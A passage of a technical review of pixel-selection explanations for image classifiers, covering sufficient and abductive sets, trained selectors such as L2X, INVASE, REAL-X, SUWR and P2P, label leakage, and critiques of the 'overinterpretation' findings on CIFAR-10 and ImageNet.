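All the sets so far are sufficient against a particular baseline. An abductive explanation meets a much stronger requirement. It is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the decision the same whatever values the other pixels take. The counterpart for necessary sets is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of pixels for which some new values change the decision while all other pixels stay the same.

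For the five-pixel picture with every pixel at 1, the stronger requirement makes no difference, because if x1, x3 and x4 are 1, then f is 2 for all four combinations of x2 and x5. It matters when a pixel can count against the decision. Suppose the classifier uses f − x5 instead of f, and the picture has x5 = 0 and the other pixels at 1. The set {1,3,4} is still sufficient with a baseline of 0. But setting x5 to 1 lowers the result to 1, so an abductive explanation has to include the dark pixel x5, as in {1,3,4,5}. A search with a baseline of 0 would not find that x5 matters, because masking x5 leaves it unchanged.

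Kelly and Chockler define intermediate requirements, under which a set must be sufficient in several contexts, for example against several backgrounds or regardless of which other pixels of the same picture are visible. The small ladybug set fails the second requirement, because showing a few more pixels changed the classifier's label from ladybug to eft. If the contexts include every possible filling, their definition is equivalent to that of an abductive explanation.

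The first drawback of the full guarantee is that it can require large sets of pixels. A set that covers 3.3% of a picture leaves about 48,500 locations free, and the guarantee must hold for every possible filling of them, including a large, clear photograph of a fire engine with a few ladybug pixels in it. A set that keeps the label "ladybug" even then may have to contain most of the picture. Chockler and colleagues say that this kind of requirement gives much less intuitive results for images.

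The guarantee is easier to meet if the other pixels are allowed to change only slightly. But those pixels then still show roughly the same content, so the proof doesn't establish that the selected pixels would be enough on their own.

The second drawback is the amount of computation. A photograph has far too many possible fillings to test them all, so a proof of the guarantee has to use the network's weights. Each rectified unit either passes on its input or outputs 0, and a proof may have to consider up to 2^n combinations for n units. VGG's first layer alone has about 3.2 million units. Kelly and Chockler point out that efficient methods for abductive explanations usually assume that the model is monotone or linear, and image classifiers are neither.

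*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test. It requires the label to stay the same with probability at least τ when the unselected regions are filled with random replacements from a given source. For example, if the label stays the same in all 1,000 of 1,000 random fillings, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such fillings would change it. The test does not cover fillings that the source rarely or never produces, such as patterns designed to fool the network.

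The method was tested on PointNet and PointMLP, two networks that classify three-dimensional shapes made of points rather than photographs. It divides a shape into regions and uses a logic solver to propose small combinations, which it then tests with random replacements. When a combination fails, the solver rules out every smaller combination within it. This saves many tests, but it is valid only if adding regions never makes a sufficient combination insufficient. Where that assumption fails, as it did for the ladybug, checking each region in turn can show only that no single region can be removed on its own, the same limited guarantee that backward selection gives.

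## Networks trained to select pixels, and how a selection can leak the label

The searches described so far start from scratch for every picture. A selector is a neural network that, once trained, chooses the pixels in a single run. It outputs a mask, which marks the pixels to keep. A second network, the predictor, classifies the picture with only those pixels visible. Training adjusts the selector so that the predictor classifies well with few pixels. This is called instance-wise selection because each picture gets its own set of pixels, whereas SurvNet chose one set for the whole dataset.

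### Learning to Explain and INVASE

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which explains an existing network by selecting k pixels per picture. The selected pixels should have as much mutual information as possible with the network's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X_S; Y) = E[log (p(Y | X_S) / p(Y))]

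Here X_S denotes the values of the selected pixels, and Y the class that the network outputs. Since p(Y) does not depend on the selection, L2X only has to maximize the average of log p(Y | X_S), so it is trained to select the k pixels that best predict the network's output.

Suppose all 32 versions of the five-pixel picture are equally likely and every pixel in the current picture is 1. With no pixels visible, the probability of "object" is 6/32, or 0.19. It rises to 0.38 if x3 is visible, to 0.75 if x3 and x4 are visible, and to 1 if x1 or x2 is visible as well. For k = 3, the best selections are therefore {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}, the two minimal sufficient sets.

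Nobody can calculate p(Y | X_S) for photographs, so L2X trains a predictor to estimate it from pictures in which the unselected pixels are set to 0. During training, L2X adds random noise to the selector's scores and turns them into weights close to 0 or 1, so that gradient descent can train the selector. After training, it keeps the k pixels with the highest scores.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a small convolutional network that distinguished the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST with 99.7% accuracy. They divided each picture into 49 patches and selected four. When the other patches were blacked out, the original network gave the same label for 95.8% of the test pictures. But the background in MNIST is also black, so blacking out the empty patches on the left side of a 3 doesn't change them. The selection can therefore leave them out, even though strokes there would make the digit an 8.

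A fixed k is also wasteful. If x3 is 0, that pixel alone settles that there is no object, yet L2X with k = 3 must select two more. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, let the number of pixels vary from picture to picture. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) gives the quantity that INVASE minimises as

KL(p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S)) + λ|S|

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the prediction from the selected pixels differs from the prediction from the full picture. The second adds λ for each selected pixel. With λ = 0.1, the best choice is three pixels when every pixel is 1, and x3 alone when x3 is 0 and the other pixels are 1. *Hide&Seek* (2026), a more recent selection method, explains that minimising the average of the first term is equivalent to the earlier goal of maximising the average of log p(Y | X_S).

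The two methods differ in what they explain. L2X learns from the outputs of an existing network, and one can check its selections on that network, as Chen and colleagues did. INVASE trains its predictor on the true labels, as Covert and colleagues point out, so its selections explain a new predictor that receives only the selected pixels. The predictor cannot use pixels that it never receives, but this does not guarantee a correct explanation, because the selector receives the whole picture.

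### How a selection can leak the label

Suppose a selector keeps only the top-left pixel of every cat picture and only the bottom-right pixel of every dog picture. The predictor can then classify every picture correctly by checking which corner is visible. The selector has already classified the picture, and the pixel it keeps shows no part of the animal.

Training the two networks together encourages such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the picture fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of pixels selects at most one pixel per picture. A photograph has far more pixels than ImageNet has classes. When Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select one pixel from each MNIST digit, its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network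 that saw all 784 pixels. These networks were fully connected, not convolutional, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.

A selector can also leave out a pixel that determines which others matter. In simulations with eleven inputs, the label depended on one group of the other inputs when x11 was negative and on another when it was positive. The selector could look at x11 and show the predictor only the relevant group, and the predictor could infer the sign of x11 from which group it received. Across three such tests, L2X selected x11 in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although x11 mattered in every case.

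Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define the problem precisely. Let x_S be the values of the selected pixels and x_R those of the rest. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

In the example with cats and dogs, the left side is about 0.5 for "cat", because the colour of a corner pixel says little about the animal. The right side is 1 if the selector chose the top-left corner. Similarly, a selector has no feature leakage if

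p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R | x_S, the selector chose S)

so that the choice of pixels reveals nothing about the values of the hidden ones. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the pixels in S.

This condition is strict. A selector for the five-pixel picture might show x3 if it is 0, and otherwise show x4 if that is 0. Whenever it shows only x4, one can infer that x3 is 1, so it has feature leakage, even though x4 = 0 settles the decision. Searches such as ReX also use the whole picture to choose pixels, but they test their sets on a fixed network, which cannot learn a code from the selector. Leakage is a more serious problem if someone trains a new network on the selected pixels, as in experiments that keep only 5% of each picture, or claims that a prediction used those pixels alone.

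Explanations can leak the label even without a trained selector. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this can happen with SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, which rate inputs for a chosen class. If the user chooses the true class, the top-rated inputs can leave out evidence against it and so predict the label better than the full input does. For example, if a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. Choosing the predicted class instead avoids leaking the true label, but can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

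### Training the predictor on random masks

The predictor can learn a code only if it is trained on the selector's masks. REAL-X (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains the predictor on random masks that keep each pixel with probability one half, whatever the picture shows. The selector then learns to choose pixels from which this predictor can predict the label.

They used the same idea to evaluate other methods with EVAL-X, a separate network that is trained on randomly masked pictures and classifies a picture from the pixels a selector chose. An evaluator trained on the selections themselves would also learn how they encode the label, so it would rate L2X's single-pixel selections highly. The table shows the results for MNIST. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains the selector and predictor together.

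| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to chance for ten digits. In the simulations, REAL-X always selected x11 but also selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE did.

Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, using convolutional networks to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's selections gave an accuracy of 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. These rankings are valuable because they don't depend on EVAL-X, which learns in the same way as REAL-X's own predictor and may therefore favour REAL-X.

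Another weakness of EVAL-X is that its training includes practically no very small selections, because a random mask keeps about 392 of MNIST's 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300. This may account for some of the drop in accuracy on such selections, but it can hardly explain the result for L2X, since one pixel's value is little help in identifying the digit.

Random masks also do not remove leakage completely. Suppose a picture has eleven pixels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is "bright" if at least six are 1. A predictor trained on random masks learns, correctly, that a visible 1 makes "bright" more likely. A single pixel chosen at random predicts the label 62% of the time. But a selector that receives the whole picture can make the predictor right every time, without any code between the two networks, by showing one pixel with the majority value and hiding the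 evidence against the label.

Oosterhuis and colleagues demonstrated leakage in REAL-X with a test on ten binary inputs. Each method had to predict the square of x1x2 + x3x4 + x5x6 + x7x8 + x9x10. All 1,024 possible inputs were available for training, so it was possible to calculate the lowest error that any selector without leakage could achieve for a given number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet, a single network that both selects and predicts, predicted the result perfectly from only two inputs. Without leakage, perfect prediction requires at least one input from each of the five pairs.

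### Revealing pixels in steps

To rule out leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues developed SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion". It works as follows:

1. Start with every pixel hidden.
2. Use only the pixels revealed so far to decide whether to stop.
3. If the process continues, use the same pixels to decide which to reveal next.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without ever hiding a pixel again, up to a maximum number of steps.
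5. Classify the picture from the revealed pixels.

Since SUWR never reads a pixel before selecting it, the values of the hidden pixels cannot influence the selection. For the five-pixel classifier, it could always reveal x3 first and stop if x3 is 0. Otherwise it would reveal x4, then x1 if x4 is 1, and then x2 if x1 is 0. Over all 32 pictures, it would reveal an average of 1.88 pixels. A selector that reads the whole picture and reveals the smallest set that settles the decision would average only 1.44, and one that reveals a single pixel for "object" and none for "no object" would average 0.19. These lower averages are possible only with leakage, so a smaller selection is not necessarily a better explanation.

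In the test with ten inputs, SUWR came close to the best possible result without leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues also compared it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with REAL-X and with a method that selects the same pixels for every picture, using fully connected networks throughout. SUWR was more accurate than both for the same number of pixels, although its lead over the fixed selection was marginal above 30 pixels on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, where the methods selected patches of 3 by 3 pixels, SUWR with six patches was more accurate than the fixed selection with ten. REAL-X did worse than the fixed selection on both datasets. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage makes REAL-X overfit, with the selector and predictor exploiting patterns that do not carry over to new pictures.

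The order in which SUWR selects patches is also informative. For one picture of a 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was empty, which ruled out 8. When the researchers filled that patch with grey, the prediction changed to 8. L2X did not need to select empty patches as evidence, as SUWR did here, because it fills hidden patches with black.

To keep this guarantee, SUWR has to choose its first patch without seeing any of the picture, by the same rule every time. Like SurvNet's fixed selection, this suits centred digits better than photographs. Each step also requires another run of the selector. Like INVASE, SUWR explains only its own predictor.

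### Selecting regions instead of pixels

A selection that doesn't leak the label can still be uninformative. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) removed 80% of the pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures in an evenly spaced pattern, and a classifier trained on such pictures lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. Since neighbouring pixels are similar, removing pixels this way mainly lowers the resolution. The pattern is the same for every picture, so it cannot leak the label, but it also doesn't show what the classifier recognised.

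Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that methods should select meaningful regions rather than single pixels. Their argument is convincing for a predictor that can adapt to the masks during training, because the number of selected pixels is then a poor measure of how much information remains. It applies less directly to a fixed network, which might not recognise an image with most of its pixels missing.

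The P2P method first divides each picture into about 100 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A convolutional selector, MobileNetV3, gives each superpixel a probability of being selected and also learns which superpixels tend to belong together. A small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, then classifies the picture with the unselected superpixels blacked out.

P2P also adjusts the size of the selection to each picture. During training, it draws a random limit between 5% and 100% of the pixels, and penalises the selector only if the expected selection exceeds that limit. For a new picture, it raises the limit step by step until the classifier gives some class a probability of at least 0.8 for ImageNet, or 0.99 for the other datasets. Pictures that are harder to classify therefore get larger selections.

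The table compares P2P with a classifier that sees the whole picture and one that sees evenly spaced pixels. COCO-10 and ImageNet-9 are smaller collections of photographs with ten and nine classes, respectively. The last column gives the share of P2P's selected pixels that lie on the object, with the share for a random selection in brackets.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, evenly spaced | Accuracy, P2P | On the object |
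|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 20% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.5% | – |
| COCO-10 | about 40% | 89.4% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 47.0% (25.5%) |
| ImageNet-9 | about 30% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 69.3% (38.5%) |
| ImageNet | about 50% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 68.7% | – |

P2P is hardly more accurate than evenly spaced pixels, and on ImageNet it is less accurate. Its advantage is that people can see which parts of the picture it kept. But on ImageNet it keeps about half of the picture, so its selections narrow down the explanation much less than they do on CIFAR-10. Raising the required probability from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the ImageNet accuracy to 70.2%, but the selection then covers 73% of the picture.

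REAL-X had an accuracy of 84.0% on COCO-10, and only 33.3% of its selected pixels lay on the object. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest that its predictor, which has only learned from random masks, cannot adapt to the selector's more structured ones. They also tested COMET, a method that dims unimportant pixels instead of removing them. When they inverted COMET's masks, so that the important pixels were dimmed instead, accuracy on ImageNet-9 barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.3%. The classifier could evidently still use the dimmed pixels, which is a good reason for P2P to remove pixels completely.

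Selecting pixels outside the object can be correct, because a bed can help identify a bedroom scene and a road can help identify a car. Vandenhirtz and Vogt therefore also used pictures with objects pasted into unrelated scenes, where only the object predicts the label. In these pictures, 83.0% of the pixels P2P selected lay on the object, compared with 22.9% for a random selection.

These results make a code based on arbitrary locations unlikely, but they do not rule out leakage. P2P's selector sees the whole picture and trains together with the classifier, as in INVASE. It could leave out regions that suggest another class. The classifier would then reach the required probability sooner, and the selection would look small and convincing. Superpixels also tend to follow the edges of objects, so the outline of a selected region can carry information in addition to its contents. Vandenhirtz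 and Vogt checked whether P2P's predictions depend on the selected regions by adding and removing them in order of importance, but they used the classifier trained with the selector. A separately trained evaluator would be a better test for leakage, provided its training included masks made of regions and not only of random pixels.

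## What very small pixel sets show about learned features

Backward selection masks the least useful pixels first and tests the remaining sets on a fixed network, which cannot learn a code from them. Even so, the sets it finds in photographs often look like a few dozen specks of colour. In 2021, Carter and colleagues presented such sets as evidence about what image classifiers learn. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier classifies an image with high confidence based on parts that mean nothing to people.

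Overinterpretation is harder to detect than overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but worse on new ones. If a meaningless pattern also occurs in the test images, relying on it doesn't lower test accuracy. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in pictures where dermatologists already suspected cancer.

### Fifty-one pixels per picture

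Carter and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, ResNet20, the much larger ResNet18, and VGG16, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. They masked pixels by replacing them with the dataset mean. For pictures that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels were enough, on average, to preserve that confidence.

They then reduced every training and test picture to the 51 pixels (5%) that survived backward selection longest. The table shows the accuracy on test pictures, with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

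| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Masking all but the selected 5% of pixels in each picture lowered ResNet20's accuracy from 92.52% to 92.48%. New ResNet20 networks trained and tested only on selected pixels reached 92.49%. The original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures.

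Four people tried the same task on 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They named 19.2% of the pictures correctly when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when they saw 30%, and 68.2% when they saw 50%. Human accuracy on unmasked CIFAR-10 pictures is about 94%, and guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than guessing with 5% of the pixels because they could use colour, since blue pixels make an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

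Pixels selected for one network were classified much less accurately by others. One ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on the pixels selected for it. On those same pixels, accuracy was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from different random starting weights, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues applied their faster, gradient-based search to Inception v3. On average, 9.1% of a picture was enough for 90% confidence, ranging by class from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Many of the pixels lay near the borders of the pictures. In a picture of a pizza, they followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. The examples shown also include such small sets for a vision transformer and for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist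 adversarial examples, which are pictures altered imperceptibly to cause mistakes.

### The argument from small sets to meaningless features

The case that these networks overinterpret their inputs has four steps:

1. A few pixels are sufficient for a confident decision.
2. People see nothing meaningful in those pixels.
3. New networks trained only on such pixels classify new pictures well, so the pixels carry a signal that generalises.
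4. The networks therefore rely on meaningless patterns in the data, and may fail on pictures that lack them.

Step 1 is certain for the masked pictures because the search checks every set on the network, but the conclusion is about full pictures. A network can respond to 51 pixels when it receives nothing else and still classify differently when the other 973 are visible.

Suppose we change the five-pixel classifier so that it subtracts 1 from f whenever x5 is 1 and x1 is 0. With every pixel at 1, the score is still 2. The set {2,3,4} is sufficient with a baseline of 0, because masking x5 prevents the subtraction. But masking only x1 in the full picture lowers the score to 1, so the decision depends on a pixel that the sufficient set leaves out. Masking only x2, which is in the set, does not change the score.

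Kelly and Chockler prove that, for a monotone classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. For other classifiers, the two can have no pixels in common, like {2,3,4} and {1} here. So even if a set of sky pixels is sufficient, the network may still have needed the traffic light. Carter and colleagues noticed that their search often discarded the most salient pixels of an ImageNet picture first. This shows that the network did not need those pixels when enough others remained, but they may still have influenced the original decision.

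*Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, MIT EECS's article about the study, makes the stronger claim that the network recognised traffic lights and street signs by things like patterns in the sky, regardless of what else the picture showed. Establishing this would require pasting the same sky pixels into pictures with other contents and checking whether the label stayed the same. The article also proposes finding the smallest set of pixels that a self-driving car's network classifies as a stop sign, and worrying if the set shows a tree branch. Such a result would be a good reason to test the network on branches without signs, but it would not show that the network ignores the sign.

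### How a network reacts to unfamiliar pictures

The original networks were not trained on pictures with 95% of the pixels masked, and their accuracy on 51 random pixels was no better than chance. There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search can find selections that work even if the networks handle almost all such pictures badly. Jain and colleagues showed that a ResNet-50 can respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the visible pixels, so some of the selections may work for that reason.

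Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why this matters for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a network has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain its decision about a word, someone replaces the word with a special symbol for "missing" and compares the outputs. The network never saw this symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its design and random starting weights, not on anything it learned from the data. An explanation based on this comparison is therefore partly arbitrary.

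This could be why the second ResNet18 scored only 25.8%. The two networks differed only in the randomness of training and classified most full pictures the same way, but their outputs may have differed on unfamiliar masked ones. Carter and colleagues' explanation is that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that predict the class, and each network learns different ones. Both explanations predict poor transfer, so the 25.8% score is not evidence for one over the other.

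To make text models familiar with masked inputs, Hase and colleagues added a randomly masked copy of every training example, leaving 5% to 50% of the words visible. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. If image classifiers trained in this way still failed on one another's selections, unfamiliarity with masks would be a less likely cause.

When the network classifies one of these selections, it receives a picture in which 95% of the pixels have new values, and the choice of which pixels to replace was optimised to produce a high output. Carter and colleagues stress that their selections differ from adversarial examples because every visible pixel keeps its original colour and nobody has added a pattern, but this description fits only the 51 visible pixels, not the whole picture.

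### What it means that people cannot recognise the pixels

The 19.2% is easy to misread because the networks chose the pixels. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reexamines a 2016 study in which people chose the pieces instead. In that study, Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer name the object. The share of people who recognised it dropped by 0.71 between the smallest recognisable piece and the next smaller one. For computer vision programs tested on the same pieces, the drop was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that the programs lacked features critical for recognition.

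The 2020 paper repeated the search using a convolutional network, BagNet-33, to choose the pieces. The network's probability for the correct class then dropped by 0.99 on the original pictures. Recognition thus fails suddenly at some point for both people and the network, but on different pieces of the picture. The paper points out that people do poorly on pieces chosen by machines, and that it would be absurd to conclude from this that people lack something critical for recognition.

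The same caution applies to the 51-pixel selections. People recognised 19.2% of the pictures, but a ResNet18 scored only 25.8% on another ResNet18's selections. The two tests used different pictures and selections, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the accuracy a ResNet18 achieves on its own selections disappears when a near-identical network classifies them, so people's low score does not by itself show that people and networks use different features.

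The networks that did well had been retrained on 50,000 masked pictures, while the four human participants saw no training examples. With practice, people might also have learned to use the colours and positions of single pixels. A pattern that people can't recognise in isolation can still come from something meaningful. For example, three brown pixels may lie on a dog's ear even though nobody could identify an ear from them.

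### Does retraining show a real signal?

Carter and colleagues use step 3 to address the suspicion that the networks are simply overconfident on strange pictures. They argue that if the selected pixels contained no real signal, a new network could not learn from them and then classify new test pictures correctly. But they selected the pixels in both the training and test pictures using a network that had seen the whole picture, so the selection could leak the label.

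Carter and colleagues chose the pixels for the class that the first network predicted, not for the true class, so the pixels chosen from a misclassified picture don't reveal its true label. But the selection can still reveal the first network's prediction, which is correct more than 92% of the time.

They also trained new networks on pixels that a different architecture had selected, and took the good results as evidence that the selections contain patterns any network can use. The table suggests another explanation. Each row gives the accuracy of new networks trained and tested on one network's selections.

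| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than on which one learned from them. ResNet20 was more accurate with 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 than with all 1,024 pixels, which gave 92.5%. The full picture contains everything in the 51 pixels, so the improvement must come from the selection, which gave ResNet20 information about how ResNet18 had already classified the picture.

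Selected pixels could reveal a picture's class through their positions, their colours, or both. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much the positions alone can reveal. They trained a ResNet-18 on masks of CIFAR-10 pictures, which showed which pixels an attribution method had ranked as most important but not their colours. With the most revealing masks, the network classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

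Rong and colleagues also found that a network with three convolutional layers could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the dataset mean. Carter and colleagues filled their masked pixels the same way, so their new networks could have used the positions of those pixels too. The two studies produced their masks with different methods, however, so the direct test would be to train a network on the backward-selection masks alone. Researchers still have to guard against this kind of leakage, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes an extra evaluation to do so.

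Leakage would also explain why the selections transfer so badly to existing networks but so well to new ones. New networks learn during training how another network's selections encode the class, which existing networks were never trained to do.

On ImageNet, too, a ResNet50 classified only 45.1% of the pictures correctly from the 10% of pixels it had selected, but new ResNet50s trained on its selections reached 65.7%. The new networks must have used the selected pixels in a way that the original did not, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what the original relied on.

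On ImageNet, random pixels were also nearly as useful as selected ones. Inception v3 networks trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels. Random pixels did better, with 85.4% against 83.7%, when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five most probable. This would make sense if the selection keeps evidence for the predicted class and discards evidence for the others.

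Random positions cannot leak the label, so the results for random pixels show that sparse pixels carry a real signal. That signal may be ordinary, because a random 10% of an Inception v3 input is still almost 9,000 pixels, enough to show the main colours and rough layout of the scene.

Carter and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. When they tested the retrained ResNet20 networks on full pictures, accuracy was only 21.0%. They explain that these networks were not trained on full pictures and may rely on different features from networks that were. Retraining can therefore show that a signal exists, but showing that the original networks use it requires separate evidence.

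### Overconfidence, ties and picture borders

Overconfidence could also make the sets too small. A network that reports 99% confidence when it is right only 95% of the time will reach the 99% threshold with too few pixels. Carter and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the outputs to match the actual accuracy. The average set grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the picture for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test pictures reached the threshold after the correction. The sets were still far smaller than the 30% at which people recognised four pictures in ten, so overconfidence cannot explain why the two ResNets' sets are so small.

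The positions of the selected pixels are less reliable than the sizes of the sets. Across the CIFAR-10 test pictures, ResNet20's selected pixels were concentrated along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that the rule for breaking ties caused this. When masking any of several pixels leaves the output equally high, the program has to choose one, and if it always follows the same order, the remaining pixels can cluster on one side. When they repeated the search on 1,000 pictures, adding a tiny amount of noise to the outputs to break ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

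The gradient-based search shifted the positions again, selecting many pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 images even for ResNet18, whose ordinary backward selections had not shown this pattern. Carter and colleagues reply that every set is still sufficient, whichever search found it, and that people cannot recognise the pixels in either case. This defends the claim that small unrecognisable sets exist, but it does not support inferring from the clustering at the borders that a network relies heavily on backgrounds. The border pixels on ImageNet also came from the gradient-based search, so some of the clustering there may be due to the search rather than to Inception v3.

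### Ensembles and input dropout

One of two ways Carter and colleagues tried to reduce overinterpretation was to use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks. They used either five networks of the same architecture or all 15 networks of the three architectures. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks and had larger sufficient sets. A set that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another, so the average score is high only when the visible pixels contain evidence for several networks.

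Input dropout sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. With it, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10-C, a version with added noise, blur and other distortions, accuracy rose by about 5 to 6 points, for example from 69.4% to 75.5% for ResNet20. The sufficient pixel sets also grew. Carter and colleagues suspect that dropout disrupts patterns that depend on a few exact pixels.

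The better accuracy on distorted pictures is useful whatever its cause, but the evidence that either method makes networks rely on more meaningful features is indirect. Carter and colleagues treat larger sets as more meaningful because people recognised more pictures when they saw more pixels. That test added pixels from the same picture, using the same network's ranking, and did not compare a large set from an ensemble with a small one from a single network. An ensemble's set could simply combine several groups of specks, each suited to one member.

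In an interview for the MIT EECS article, Carter mostly blames the datasets and asks how to change them so that networks learn to classify more like people do. The article suggests photographing objects under controlled conditions against uninformative backgrounds. This would remove the bamboo behind the panda, but it would not necessarily stop networks from making confident predictions from a few scattered pixels of the panda itself.

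### Fifteen networks on the same pictures

Networks other than those of 2021 also have small sufficient sets. In their 2025 comparison, Kelly and colleagues used ReX, which ranks pixels by their estimated causal responsibility, to find sufficient sets for 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the range of average set sizes within each architecture and the accuracy on the 500 pictures with available true labels.

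| Architecture | Type | Average set size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | convolutional | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | vision transformer | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | vision transformer | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | convolutional | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | convolutional | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The differences between architectures were statistically significant, but they do not separate convolutional networks from transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, has pixel sets about as small as those of EVA, a transformer with up to a billion parameters.

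Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. However, the networks with the smallest sets were among the most accurate on these pictures, so the comparison does not directly support this. Kelly and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that a small set can be a sign of robustness to masks. ReX sets masked pixels to zero, and a network that copes well with such unusual pictures will keep its label with fewer visible pixels. The dropout experiment on CIFAR-10 complicates this explanation, because training with missing pixels made the sets larger.

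The size of a pixel set also depends on the search method. Kelly and colleagues, using ReX, report an average of 23.9% of the pixels for Inception v3, even though their sets only have to keep the same class on top. Carter and colleagues needed 9.1% to reach 90% confidence with the same architecture. Some of the difference arises because they included only pictures that the network already classified with that much confidence. But their search could also pick out scattered pixels, while ReX divides the picture into rectangles and tends to find connected areas. The sizes from ReX can be compared with one another, but they are not the smallest possible.

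Kelly and colleagues compared the positions of the selected pixels by taking the most accurate network of each architecture and measuring the overlap between their sets with the Dice coefficient. The coefficient is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no shared pixels. The averages ranged from 0.14 between EVA and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT. Sets of different sizes cannot reach 1. If EVA's average set lay entirely inside Inception's, their coefficient would be only about 0.38. The measured 0.14 is well below that, so the sets differ in position as well as size.

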